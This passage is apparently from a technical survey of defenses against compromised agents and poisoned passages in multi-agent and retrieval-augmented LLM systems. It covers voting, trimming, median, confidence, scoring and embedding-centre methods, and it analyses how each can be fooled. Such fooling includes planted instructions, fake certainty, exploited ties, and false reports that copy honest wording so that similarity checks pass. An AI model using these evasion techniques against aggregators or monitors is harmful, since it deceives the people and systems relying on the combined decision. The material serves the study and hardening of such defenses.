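Keyword aggregation works well when the answer is a name. It does much worse when the answer is a verdict, because its keywords leave out verbs and the word "not". In the release example, the false report changes only two verbs of an honest one, "failed" to "passed" and "hold" to "approve". If the model's answers used the wording of these reports, the honest and false reports would produce the same keywords, and the final prompt would not show the disagreement.

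Asking for one of a fixed set of options is simpler. The certified accuracy in the table is almost twice as high for multiple choice as for free text, but part of the difference arises because choosing an answer is easier than producing one. Without a defense, Llama-2-7B scored 79% on the multiple-choice questions and 61% on the free-text ones.

Agents can still explain their answers, as long as the vote counts only their verdicts. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) examined whether a committee gains anything by also requiring agreement on the reasons. They prove that whenever enough agents agree on the reasoning to guarantee a valid verdict, the verdicts alone already have a sufficient lead. In their experiments, the rule that required agreement on reasons and the rule that counted only verdicts accepted the same tasks.

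Ties, however, can let attackers overturn an honest majority. Xu and colleagues found this flaw in their own protocol. Eight honest agents split five to three for "insufficient" over "support", and two compromised agents then voted "support" to make it five all. The published tie-breaking rule favoured "support", so the protocol certified the honest minority's verdict. The fix was to require a lead of at least one vote. For the release decision, the obvious rule is to hold on a tie.

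### Grouping answers by meaning

When a question has no short list of possible answers, a program can group the answers by entailment. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second, and natural language inference (NLI) models estimate whether this holds. Two answers count as the same if each entails the other in the context of the question. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) gives the example of "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein". Researchers mostly use this method to measure a model's uncertainty by sampling several answers and seeing how much their meanings vary, a setting where nobody is trying to fool the comparison.

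The mutual entailment test is so strict that two correct descriptions of mammals fail it because one adds "like humans and dogs", in an example from *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024). Seven honest release reports with different details might therefore form seven groups, leaving the two identical false reports as the largest group. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared groups formed by mutual entailment with a human rater's groups and found scores from 0.61 to 0.89 on measures where 1 is perfect.

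A further problem is that the judgments need not be transitive. In logic, if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. An NLI model judges each pair separately, so nothing forces it to be consistent. Consider these answers:

- A: "Do not release until the rollback works."
- B: "Release once the rollback works."
- C: "Release, since the rollback works."

*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning* and *HEDGE* (2025) both put all answers connected by a chain of matches into one group. If a model matches A with B and B with C but not A with C, then A and C still count as the same answer, even if one means "hold" and the other means "approve".

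*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) instead compares each new answer with one representative of each group. If the representative is the group's first member, as in *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025), the grouping depends on the order in which answers are added. For example, if B matches both A and C but A and C don't match each other, the order A, B, C gives {A, B} and {C}, while C, B, A gives {B, C} and {A}. Starting with B puts all three together.

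This undermines the vote-counting proofs, which assume that a compromised answer changes only its own vote. Suppose seven honest reports resemble A and the two compromised ones are B and C. If A matches B and B matches C, chaining those matches can put all nine reports in one group. If the program then picks a sentence to represent the group, it may pick C. A safer method is to fix the options beforehand and label each answer in a separate call that includes no other answers, so that a compromised answer can affect only its own label.

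### Contradictions and misled judges

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on RobustRAG, look for contradictions instead. Their system, *ReliabilityRAG*, also answers from each passage separately. An NLI model then identifies which answers contradict each other, and the system keeps the largest set of passages whose answers are all compatible, breaking ties in favor of passages the search engine ranked higher. A passage whose answer includes extra details can stay in the set as long as that answer contradicts none of the others. Finally, the language model answers from the full text of the remaining passages.

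With GPT-4o-mini and ten passages, ReliabilityRAG answered 76% of RealtimeQA questions correctly without an attack, and 70% when the top-ranked passage contained a planted instruction. RobustRAG scored 71% and 68%, and undefended RAG 77% and 49%. ReliabilityRAG did much better than RobustRAG on biographies, scoring 80 out of 100 without an attack, compared with 61. None of these figures is a certified accuracy.

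ReliabilityRAG's proof depends on the accuracy of its NLI model. If that model made no errors, the largest compatible set would be exactly the honest passages whenever c is less than n/2. The more realistic theorem assumes that c is at most n/5, that n is large enough, and that both kinds of NLI error are rare. With eight honest answers, for example, the probability of finding a false contradiction between two of them must be below 1 in 16. The attacker also writes some of the NLI model's input, so the model's error rate on ordinary text may not apply. The model Shen and colleagues used was about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. RobustRAG's certificate needs no such assumption about what the attacker writes.

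The risk is greater when a single model reads all the answers and picks the winner, because one answer can include instructions about how to treat the others. Wang and colleagues optimized false answers against several existing aggregation rules, with success rates of up to 100%. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), attacks misled the most vulnerable judge, the small model Gemma-3-4B, 73.8% of the time. A committee of seven different models reduced this to 19.3% but did not provide a certified guarantee. RobustRAG limits the risk because its final prompt contains only keywords that passed the threshold.

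Other recent certificates protect different things. *PRA-RAG* (2026) limits how far planted passages can move the combined meaning in embedding space. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) addresses false training data by dividing the data into separate parts, training a model on each, and having the models vote on every token. It distinguishes stability, where no token changes, from validity, where the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output.

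Validity seems the more useful goal for free text. Suppose nine votes on the first word of a decision split four for "Hold", four for "Wait" and one for "Approve". Changing one vote can decide between "Hold" and "Wait", which does no harm, but "Approve" needs three changed votes to win outright. Ghitu and Wicker also warn that a certificate for one token assumes the earlier tokens have not changed. RobustRAG's decoding certificate deals with this by following every possible beginning of the answer.

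### When the sources reply to one another

The text of a web page doesn't depend on the other search results, but an agent in a debate may change its answer after reading the others. The simplest solution is to collect every agent's answer before the discussion starts and vote on those. However, this loses the improvement over plain majority voting that Du and colleagues found with debate.

Alternatively, every agent could apply isolate-then-aggregate to the messages it receives in each round. If the certificate guarantees that each honest agent will send the same message as it would without the attack, the next round still has only c false messages, and the same argument applies to it. A lower bound on quality is not enough, because it allows honest agents' messages to change. If each of nine honest agents could send any of four responses, certifying the next round could mean checking 4⁹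 = 262,144 combinations.

Attackers that speak late also have an advantage, since they can read the honest messages before writing their own. Xu and colleagues tested a committee that reached a certified decision on 64% of tasks when attackers did this, compared with 72% when they wrote independently. RobustRAG's certificate already allows for this, because it assumes the attacker knows the honest passages and every detail of the defense.

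However, in a discussion, unlike with separate passages, keyword counting can treat a correction as a vote for the answer it rejects. Suppose a compromised agent claims that the highest mountain is Fuji, and an honest agent replies, "It is Everest, not Fuji." The reply adds one to the count for "Fuji" because keyword counting drops the word "not". With ten answers the threshold is 2, so the false claim and a single honest correction are enough to put the false answer in the final prompt.

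## Trimming and medians on numbers and scores

Voting works when answers match, but numbers are often close without matching. If the nine testers each recommend what percentage of users should get the release first, 4% and 5% count as different votes even though they nearly agree. A receiver can instead discard the highest and lowest numbers. This method began in distributed computing, and researchers later applied it to distributed learning, including reinforcement learning.

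### Why the middle is safe

Suppose the seven honest testers recommend 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 6 percent, and the two compromised testers both say 100. The average of all nine is about 25. A trimming filter sorts the values and removes the c lowest and the c highest, so with c = 2 it leaves 3, 4, 5, 5 and 6, which average 4.6.

Every remaining value must lie between the smallest and largest honest values. If a remaining value were larger than every honest one, the two values the filter removed from the top would be too. That would make three compromised values, but there are only two. The same argument works at the bottom. n must be at least 2c + 1, or the filter would leave nothing. The median is the result of trimming as many values as possible from each end. With nine values, removing four from each end leaves only the fifth, which is 5 here.

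This guarantee is based on counts. The same argument applies to the median in AME, but a trimming filter works on the messages before the agent reads them.

Trimming limits an attacker's influence but does not remove it. In the example, the honest testers' average is 4, but the trimmed average is 4.6. The compromised testers could have caused the same shift with a normal-looking score of 6 instead of 100, because trimming would have left the same five values. They could shift the average further if the honest testers disagreed more.

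Free text has no order of this kind. Sorting reports alphabetically would not help, because a report can fall between two honest ones and still be false, as "The rollback test passed" could between "The rollback test failed" and "We should wait". Some language-model systems have got round this by having the agents exchange numbers, and others give each text a score and trim by score.

### Agents that exchange numbers

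Language models often fail to agree on a number even when none of them is malicious. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) gave each agent a random starting value between 0 and 50 and up to 50 rounds to settle on one of those values. Only 41.6% of 600 runs without Byzantine agents succeeded, and most of the failures ran out of rounds. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models tested, succeeded 67.4% of the time, with a rate of 75.4% when the prompt did not mention malicious agents and 59.1% when it warned that there might be some.

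*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) added a trimming filter to a similar game. Fifteen honest agents, all running the small model Llama-3.2-3B, had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. In each round, every agent saw the proposals from the previous round and made a new one. A run succeeded if all the honest agents held the same number at the end. The compromised agents tried to split the group by pushing some proposals up and others down. The filter removed the c lowest and c highest proposals before an honest agent saw them. The table gives the share of ten runs that ended in agreement.

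| Temperature | c = 2, no filter | c = 2, filter | c = 4, no filter | c = 4, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

The filter clearly helps, but probably by less than the jump from 10% to 100% at temperature 0.5 suggests. In other batches of ten runs with two compromised agents, some with different numbers of rounds, the unfiltered group agreed between 20% and 70% of the time.

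Some of the benefit also occurs without attackers. When Anand and Pappas set the filter to remove the six highest and six lowest proposals in a group with no compromised agents, agreement rose from 60% to 100%. A filter that strict leaves each of the 15 agents only two or three proposals from the middle, so they have little left to disagree about.

The proofs behind such filters carry over only in part. By a classical theorem, some algorithm can guarantee agreement in a fully connected group if and only if the group has at least 3c + 1 members, where c is the number of compromised members. With 15 honest agents, this allows up to seven compromised ones. The usual algorithms then compute each agent's next value from the trimmed list by a fixed rule, such as an average, but a prompted language model may answer with any number, whatever is on the list. The filter still guarantees that every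 number the model reads lies between two honest proposals. A program could also force the model's reply into that range, but this alone would not make the agents converge. Applying the fixed rule would make them converge, but it would also make the language model unnecessary.

The compromised agents in this experiment did not know about the filter and pushed towards the extreme values it removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a more sophisticated adversary could evade it by proposing values inside the honest range. Ju and colleagues tested trimming against a harder opponent in a game with three honest agents and positions from 0 to 20. Their insider had learned to prevent agreement through both its positions and its arguments. Trimming raised the agreement rate from 14.0% to only 23.3%, compared with 45.8% for the group with neither an insider nor a filter. Against an insider that chose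 positions at random, the filtered group agreed 66.1% of the time, which again suggests that trimming helps agents converge for reasons other than security. If the filter keeps an insider's number, it also keeps the accompanying text.

Agreement was also the only goal in these games, and no number was more correct than another. A group of testers who all settled on 5% would count as a success even if the build should not be released at all. Anand and Pappas leave agreement on plans, answers and structured decisions to future work.

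Ju and colleagues had to replace trimming by value with trimming by support for multiple-choice debates, because the options have no order. Each agent ignores the dissenting neighbour whose answer has the least support among the replies the agent received. This is closer to a vote than to a median, and the result cannot be said to lie between two honest values.

### Confidence as a score

Scores give texts an order, but someone has to assign them. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the senders do this. In the simpler version of the paper's protocol, CP-WBFT, each agent states a confidence between 0 and 1 along with its answer. Agents first switch to the answer of any neighbour more confident than themselves. The system then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence, breaking ties by number of supporters. In one example,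 two agents answer "1" with confidences of 0.40 and 0.60, and a third answers "2" with 0.80. The third agent's answer wins because 0.80 is higher than the others' average of 0.50.

This lets one good agent overrule six bad ones, and Zheng and colleagues report high accuracy with six Byzantine agents out of seven. However, those Byzantine agents were weaker models that reported their confidence as asked, and each test used ten questions chosen because strong models got them right and weak ones often got them wrong. An adversary would claim a confidence of 1.0. If the seven honest testers say "hold" with a confidence of 0.95 and the two compromised ones say "approve" with 1.0, "approve" wins. A single compromised tester could do the same, so the rule offers no count-based guarantee even for c = 1.

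A second version uses a trained classifier to estimate confidence from the model's internal activations. It did much better in the tests, but the defender needs access to these activations in every agent, including the compromised ones.

### Self-Anchored Consensus

Lee and colleagues let the receiver do the scoring instead. Their protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), starts with each agent answering the question and scoring its own answer from 0 to 1. The agents then repeat four steps for a fixed number of rounds:

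1. Each agent sends its current answer to its neighbours, the agents it can communicate with.
2. It scores every answer it receives, using its own language model.
3. It finds the neighbours whose answers score strictly below its own and removes up to c of them, starting with the lowest.
4. It writes a new answer after reading its old one and the remaining answers with their scores, and scores the result.

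The limit c is called F in the paper, and it again includes honest agents that are wrong. Unlike the filter for numbers, SAC trims only the lowest scores, since a high score is supposed to be a good sign. An agent always keeps a neighbour whose answer scores at least as high as its own. A team of seven agents needs 91 model calls for six rounds.

Removing messages could split a team. Suppose ten agents form two groups of five, and each agent hears from only two members of the other group. With c = 2, every agent might remove both messages from the other group, and the groups could settle on different answers. Lee and colleagues therefore require the network to be (F+1)-robust, or (c+1)-robust in the notation used here. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside its own group. The divided team is not 3-robust,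 as c = 2 requires, because each agent has only two neighbours outside its group. A fully connected team of seven is 4-robust, which allows c = 3.

If the network meets this condition, at least one agent's answer can still reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries, after every agent has removed up to c neighbours. But that agent may be compromised. In a fully connected team of seven with three compromised, each honest agent has three honest neighbours and three compromised ones. An honest agent that scores the false answers higher may remove all three honest neighbours and hear only from the compromised ones.

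### What the score guarantee covers

The main guarantee for the filter is Property 4.3 in the paper. Let s(j) be the score that a receiver gives to agent j's answer. For every neighbour k that the receiver keeps,

s(k) ≥ min s(j), where j ranges over the reliable agents.

Every answer that passes the filter scores at least as high as the lowest-scored reliable answer. When the filter removes c neighbours, the reasoning is the same as for numbers. If a lower-scoring answer had survived, it and the c answers removed below it would all have to come from Byzantine agents, one more than the limit allows.

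The printed proof does not deal separately with a receiver that scores its own answer low. Such a receiver may remove fewer than c neighbours, or none, because it can remove only those that score below its own answer. If the receiver is reliable, the property still holds, because every answer it keeps scores at least as high as its own, which is one of the reliable answers over which the minimum is taken. But the guarantee may be nearly worthless in this case, because a receiver that gives its own correct answer 0.1 will keep a false answer that it scores at 0.3, even if every other reliable answer scores above 0.8.

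The property can fail if the receiver is itself faulty. Suppose the receiver scores its own wrong answer 0.1, two reliable answers 0.8 and 0.9, and a false answer 0.3. Nothing scores below 0.1, so the filter removes nothing and the false answer stays, although both reliable answers score far higher. The assumed limit on Byzantine neighbours does not apply to faulty receivers either. This gap is important because the protocol is also meant to help faulty agents correct themselves.

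### The comparison with CP-WBFT

Lee and colleagues compared SAC with CP-WBFT on 100 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. Each team had one attacker and six honest agents, four running GPT-4o-mini and two running the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. After six rounds, the majority of the honest agents was right on 78% to 79% of the problems with SAC, depending on the network, and on 38% to 49% with CP-WBFT.

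The attacker always claimed a confidence of 1.0. CP-WBFT relies on that number and SAC ignores it, so the result is strong evidence against trusting stated confidence. It is weaker evidence of how well SAC resists an attack on its own scoring, because the attacker gave a weak model's answers to unrelated questions, which a competent scorer should easily reject.

SAC mostly stopped the attacker from doing damage. The stronger agents answered 77–81% of the problems correctly before communicating and 77–80% afterwards, while the weaker ones improved from 22–26% to 26–38%. A newer test used four GPT-5.6 Sol agents and three attackers on problems from another mathematics competition. The honest agents got every problem right on their own. After they communicated, their majority answer was right on 93.3% of problems with SAC and 10.0% with CP-WBFT.

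Mathematics also suits SAC because the scoring prompt includes an instruction to solve the problem before judging an answer. The agent deciding on the release cannot work out the right answer from the reports alone. Unless it can access the build and test the rollback, it has to judge whether a report sounds right. Lee and colleagues consider only tasks whose answers can be checked objectively, and they warn that an overconfident agent may score correct neighbours low and discard them.

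### Panels of evaluators

Another option is to have several agents score each answer and combine their scores robustly. In DecentLLMs, which Jo and Park (2025) describe in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, worker agents answer a question separately. Evaluator agents then give every answer five scores from 0 to 20, for faults such as invented facts or bad logic, with higher scores for better answers. Each evaluator's verdict on an answer is therefore a vector v of five numbers. The system combines the vectors from all N evaluators by taking their geometric median, the point z that minimizes

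‖z − v₁‖ + ‖z − v₂‖ + … + ‖z − v_N‖.

The geometric median extends the ordinary median to several dimensions. Each evaluator's vector of scores pulls the result towards itself with the same force however far away it is, so giving more extreme scores in the same direction adds no pull. The answer with the highest combined score is chosen.

Jo and Park tested this with eight honest evaluators and a growing number of compromised ones that gave full marks to a bad answer and zero to the rest. The system chose a correct answer with up to six compromised evaluators but failed with seven, although eight of the 15 were still honest. Textbooks give the geometric median a breakdown point of one half, so a minority of bad vectors cannot move it arbitrarily far. This guarantee adds little when scores are already limited to 0 to 20, because what matters then is how far the result can move within that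 range.

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, prove an error bound for panels of language-model judges that depends on the factor 1/(1 − 2α), where α is the proportion of corrupted scores. The factor is about 1.3 when one score in nine is corrupted, 7 when six in 14 are, and 15 when seven in 15 are. A panel with nearly half its scores corrupted can therefore be much less reliable than one with a large majority of honest judges.

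Robust statistics also help with accidental errors. A judge's badly formatted output may be recorded as zero on every criterion, which happened to the smallest judge 33% of the time in one of Acharya and colleagues' tests. An average would include these zeros. Acharya and colleagues prefer the geometric median to a separate median for each criterion because it treats a judge's scores as one vector, and to a trimmed mean because it doesn't require choosing how much to trim.

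### From score to truth

Trimming and medians can protect the scores from dishonest evaluators, but they cannot make honest evaluators' scores accurate. In a worked example with eight honest evaluators and one compromised one, Jo and Park's system correctly chose an answer with a combined score of 88.2. But a wrong answer scored 83.0, ahead of two correct ones with 80.4 and 55.6. The compromised evaluator had given all three of these answers zero, so the honest evaluators' scores determined their order. If the three highest-scoring answers had been missing and the other scores had stayed the same, the system would have chosen the wrong answer. Jo and Park say that the reliability of the evaluators needs work.

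Evaluators vary widely in quality. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) compared five automatic evaluators with a stand-in for the correct scores. Three had correlations of 0.73 to 0.75, one had 0.39, and one had −0.49, so it tended to give worse answers higher scores. Medians and trimmed means reduced the effect of manipulated scores in the same system, but they would not help if most of the evaluators on the panel were like the last one.

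The release decision shows how a false message gets through. Suppose the deciding agent leans towards holding and scores its own view at 0.80. It scores the seven honest reports at 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.82, 0.70 and 0.60. The last two are short and do not say how the tester checked the rollback. The two false reports include convincing detail and score 0.78 and 0.75. Four reports score below 0.80, and with c = 2, SAC removes the lowest two, which are both honest. The agent then reads five honest reports and two false ones, a smaller honest majority than it started with. Property 4.3 still holds, because 0.75 is more than 0.60.

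A panel would not necessarily correct this. Suppose four honest evaluators give one of the short reports 0.58, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.63, and give a false report 0.74, 0.75, 0.77 and 0.78. A compromised fifth evaluator gives the honest report 0 and the false one 1. The medians are then 0.60 and 0.77. The fifth evaluator has barely changed them, but the false report still ranks higher.

A larger panel helps less if its members make the same mistakes. Acharya and colleagues found correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 between the failures of different judges, where 0 means that they fail independently and 1 that they always fail together. A report that misleads one honest evaluator is therefore more likely to mislead the others, and each misled evaluator counts towards c like a compromised one.

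Ju and colleagues tested trimming by support, SAC and a version of CP-WBFT in debates between three honest agents and an insider that argued for a chosen wrong answer. This version of CP-WBFT measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer tokens, so the insider could not just claim to be certain. With no defense, the insider reduced the honest agents' accuracy from 68.9% to 25.4%. Accuracy recovered to 32.3% with CP-WBFT, 36.8% with SAC and 46.1% with trimming by support, which counted how many replies supported each answer and did not judge the quality of the arguments. The insider had not trained against any of these filters, so one that had might do more damage.

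## Taking a centre in embedding space

Trimming by score works only if someone judges each report well, but other defenses only compare the reports with one another. A program turns each report into an embedding and finds the centre of the resulting vectors, assuming that two false reports will have little effect on the centre of seven honest ones. Semantic similarity, measured as a distance or angle between embeddings, replaces the numerical distance between reinforcement-learning messages. One can prove a limit on how far an attacker can move the centre. But the proof does not cover what the text at the centre claims, and texts with opposite meanings often have very similar embeddings.

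### Two kinds of centre

The geometric median, which DecentLLMs used for vectors of five scores, also works for embeddings. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all n vectors, but it is usually not the embedding of any report, so reading it requires a model that turns vectors back into text. The medoid is the received message whose embedding has the smallest total distance to the others, so an agent can read it directly.

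*Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces* (2013) gives the standard bound on what outliers can do. Suppose the honest embeddings all lie within a distance r of some point z, and let α = c/n be the compromised share. Wherever the compromised embeddings are, the geometric median lies within

(1 − α) r / √(1 − 2α)

of z. For n = 9 and c = 2 this is about 1.04r, so two false reports can barely push the median out of the region that contains the honest ones. With c = 4 the limit is 1.67r.

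The reason is that the equal pulls of the embeddings cancel at the median. If Δ is the median's distance from z and is greater than r, each honest embedding pulls it towards z with a force of at least √(1 − r²/Δ²). The two false embeddings can resist with a force of at most 2. The forces can balance only if

7 √(1 − r²/Δ²) ≤ 2,

which gives Δ ≤ 1.04r. Acharya and colleagues describe an arrangement that reaches the general limit, with every false vector at one point just outside the honest region.

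The medoid is always one of the messages, and that message may be false. Suppose three honest reports quote test logs and four describe what a user would see, so their embeddings form two groups 10 units apart. The adversary places two identical false reports halfway between the groups. Each false report is a total distance of 35 from the other reports, compared with 40 for a report in the larger honest group and 50 for one in the smaller, so the medoid is a false report.

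Even so, the medoid cannot be arbitrarily far from the honest reports. Take any honest report h, and let D be its largest distance to another honest report. For n = 9 and c = 2, the triangle inequality (the direct distance from A to C is never longer than the distance through B) guarantees that the medoid is within 2.4D of h.

Text generation already uses medoids. In minimum-Bayes-risk decoding, a program samples N texts from a language model and keeps the text y with the highest average score

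(1/N) Σ U(y, y′),

where the sum runs over the sampled texts y′ and U measures how similar two texts are. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) points out that this selects the medoid of the samples, and researchers still develop the method, for example in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026). However, its samples normally all come from one model with no adversary among them. U can also be any useful score, so a bound that assumes a true distance may not apply.

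### How PRA-RAG chooses a centre

*PRA-RAG*, by Tan, Zheng and colleagues, combines the search for a centre with the subset counting in AME. Like RobustRAG, it defends against planted passages. The main tests use eight passages (n = 8), and the program forms all 56 subsets of three (k = 3). It joins the three embeddings in each subset end to end, in the order of the search results, to make one long vector. The distance between two subsets is the angle between their vectors.

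The program then draws a ball around each subset's vector, just large enough to hold 29 of the 56 vectors, and chooses the subset with the smallest ball. It averages that subset's three embeddings, giving more weight to passages more similar to the question, and passes the average to the language model in place of the passages. Hosted models such as GPT-5-mini accept only text, so Llama3-8B first decodes the average into text for them.

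With one planted passage (c = 1), 35 of the 56 subsets are clean, which satisfies the same majority condition as AME's median. Two planted passages would leave only 20 clean subsets, too few for the proof.

### Why the centre cannot move far

Let X be the original list of passages and X′ a version in which the attacker has replaced up to c of them. F(X) is the centre of the smallest ball that holds more than half of the subset vectors from X. R is large enough that a ball of radius R around F(X) holds more than half of the subset vectors from any X′.

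After the attack, the smallest majority ball has a new centre F(X′) and a radius r*. The ball of radius R around the old centre and the ball of radius r* around the new one each hold more than half of the vectors from X′. They must therefore share at least one, which I will call w. Angles obey the triangle inequality, so

d(F(X), F(X′)) ≤ d(F(X), w) + d(w, F(X′)) ≤ R + r*.

The ball of radius R around the old centre already holds a majority of the new vectors, so the smallest ball that holds a majority has radius r* ≤ R. The centre has therefore moved by at most 2R.

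Searching every possible point for the best centre would take too long, so the program considers only the subset vectors. Any vector in the best ball is within r* of the ball's centre and within 2r* of everything else in the ball, so using it as the centre at most doubles the radius. The second term in the sum becomes 2r*, and the limit becomes 3R, with R now measured from the approximate centre.

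To find R for eight passages, the program widens the ball until it holds 50 of the 56 vectors. If an attacker then changes one passage, the 21 subsets containing it change, but at least 29 of the 50 vectors stay where they were. If one of the passages was already planted, however, only 35 vectors are clean, so the ball has to include at least 15 that aren't. An attacker who plants a passage very different from the others can therefore make the limit much looser, even if the centre hardly moves.

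The limits in the experiments were wide, averaging between 0.84 and 2.34 radians (about 48 to 134 degrees) under attack, depending on the model, dataset and attack. A limit of 90 degrees or more allows the centre to move to a vector with no similarity to the original.

The theorem limits the angle between the long joined vectors, but the language model receives a weighted average of three shorter vectors. Tan and colleagues do not derive a limit for that average.

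### Accuracy under attack

The headline result is an accuracy of 71% and an attack success rate of 1% on MS-MARCO, a collection of web-search questions, with 20% of the passages poisoned. Twenty percent of eight passages is 1.6, which Tan and colleagues round down, so the attacker actually controlled one passage in eight, or 12.5%. Their detailed comparison on MS-MARCO used PoisonedRAG, an attack that writes passages to be retrieved for a question and to support a chosen wrong answer. Its results, in percent, include a version of PRA-RAG that gives the model the three chosen passages as text:

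| Defense | Vicuna-7B accuracy | Vicuna-7B attack success | Mistral-7B accuracy | Mistral-7B attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 33 | 33 | 18 |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 40 | 7 | 66 | 12 |
| PRA-RAG, passages as text | 71 | 2 | 59 | 4 |
| PRA-RAG, averaged embeddings | 68 | 1 | 63 | 1 |

Choosing the subset accounts for most of the protection here. PRA-RAG was also faster than RobustRAG, at about 6 seconds per question compared with 26, because the language model answers only once. With GPT-5-mini, PRA-RAG reached 59% accuracy and the attack never succeeded. It did worse on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one page. Mistral-7B's accuracy under attack on that dataset was 37% with PRA-RAG and 56% with RobustRAG, although more attacks succeeded against RobustRAG (24% compared with 3%).

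None of the four attacks in the study was designed to place a planted passage near the centre. A plot of the embeddings shows subsets with planted passages well away from the clean ones, which is the easiest case for this defense.

### What the separability assumption is for

Tan and colleagues say that their method does not assume strict geometric separability between clean and planted passages, and that the certificate holds even when the embeddings are very close. In a later appendix, they introduce a separability assumption and call it necessary. The two statements are compatible only because they support different conclusions.

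The limits of 2R and 3R do not require separation, because they follow from the triangle inequality and the number of subsets that the attacker cannot change. Counting is also enough to prove another result in the appendices, that most vectors in the ball used to calculate R are clean. But the centre of such a ball can still be a vector with a planted passage.

The conclusion that the chosen subset is free of planted passages depends on separability. The paper assumes that most of the clean vectors lie within some ball of radius R_c, and that every vector with a planted passage lies outside a larger ball with the same centre and radius R_c + Δ, where Δ is greater than zero. According to the paper, no method based on geometry can guarantee a clean choice if Δ is zero.

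Even when Δ is positive, the program can choose a vector with a planted passage. Suppose the clean vectors form two groups at the edge of the smaller ball, and a vector with a planted passage lies just outside the larger ball, between the groups. It may be closer to both groups than they are to each other, and the program would then choose it. A gap of more than twice R_c would prevent this if the smaller ball held more than half of all the vectors, but the stated assumption allows any gap above zero.

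For the release decision, the attacker would do best to copy an honest report and change the result of the rollback test. If the two versions have almost the same embedding, R may be small, and the program would then certify that the centre has hardly moved, even if its chosen subset includes the false report.

### Opposites, numbers and roles

Researchers can measure how often embeddings put contradictory texts close together. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a deployed program that compares an instruction with a rewritten version and flags the rewrite if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. It flagged none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, all of which scored at least 0.83. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96.

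A cosine of 0.96 is an angle of about 16 degrees. If one passage in a PRA-RAG subset changed by that much and the three embeddings had equal lengths, the angle between the joined vectors would be only about 9 degrees. That is well below the smallest average limit under attack, 48 degrees, though the comparison is rough because the embedding models differ.

Raising the alarm threshold would not have solved the problem, because faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99. The program did worse on rewrites that altered a quantity or weakened "must" to "should" than on plain negation.

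The main cause seems to be shared wording. In Frias's data, a typical reversal shared about 72% of its words with the original, while a faithful restatement shared about 6%. When he compared reversals and paraphrases with the same amount of shared wording, the two best embedding models scored the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time, so embeddings capture some of the difference in meaning. But an attacker can copy the wording of an honest report, while honest testers have no reason to copy one another. The study used only ten pairs per condition and one annotator.

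Other embedding models behave similarly. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) varied a long sentence about research funding that "may be available". Changing this to "may not be available" gave a cosine of 0.98 with the original, higher than the 0.96 for "may very well be available". *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes the problem partly to researchers defining similarity mainly by topic, which is the same for "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white".

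Embeddings also represent numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each paired with two answers that differed only in the number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best single result was 74%, for numbers such as 0.8, and the average for four-digit whole numbers was exactly 50%. A report that recommends releasing to 20% of users may therefore have nearly the same embedding as one that recommends 2%.

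Swapping the roles in a sentence can also reverse its meaning without changing its words. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author," with a passive version that meant the same and with a version in which the author saved the lawyer. People's similarity ratings reflected who did what, but the internal vectors of four language models mostly reflected grammatical structure. The models, from BERT to Llama 2, are old, and none of the vectors came from dedicated embedding models. In the release decision, such a swap could turn "the new build replaced the old one" into "the old build replaced the new one," which reports a successful rollback.

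The vector may still encode the missing distinction. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that in models that match captions to images, adding "not" shifted a text vector in a fairly consistent direction, by 31% of its length. If the vector's length stays the same, the original and shifted vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.95. A classifier trained on that direction might detect the negation, but the shift would have little effect on a centre based on overall similarity.

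### Averaging contradictory texts

PRA-RAG's final step raises a separate problem, because averaging the vectors of two contradictory texts may produce a claim that neither text makes. Kersting and colleagues tested this with SONAR, which converts sentences into vectors and back. One restaurant review called the food terrible and the service slow, and another called the food excellent and the service prompt. The halfway point between their vectors decoded to "The food in this restaurant is excellent and the service is slow."

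The average of the embeddings of an honest and a false release report could decode to "the rollback test failed, so approve the release", and a reader might notice that the verdict doesn't follow. It could also decode to "the rollback test passed, so hold the release", which gives the right verdict for a false reason.

When the second review had only a quarter of the weight, the decoded text kept both of the first review's claims. This may help explain why averaging reduced attack success in PRA-RAG, where a planted passage that gets into the chosen subset is averaged with two clean ones. But the weights depend on similarity to the question, and an attacker can write a passage that scores highly.

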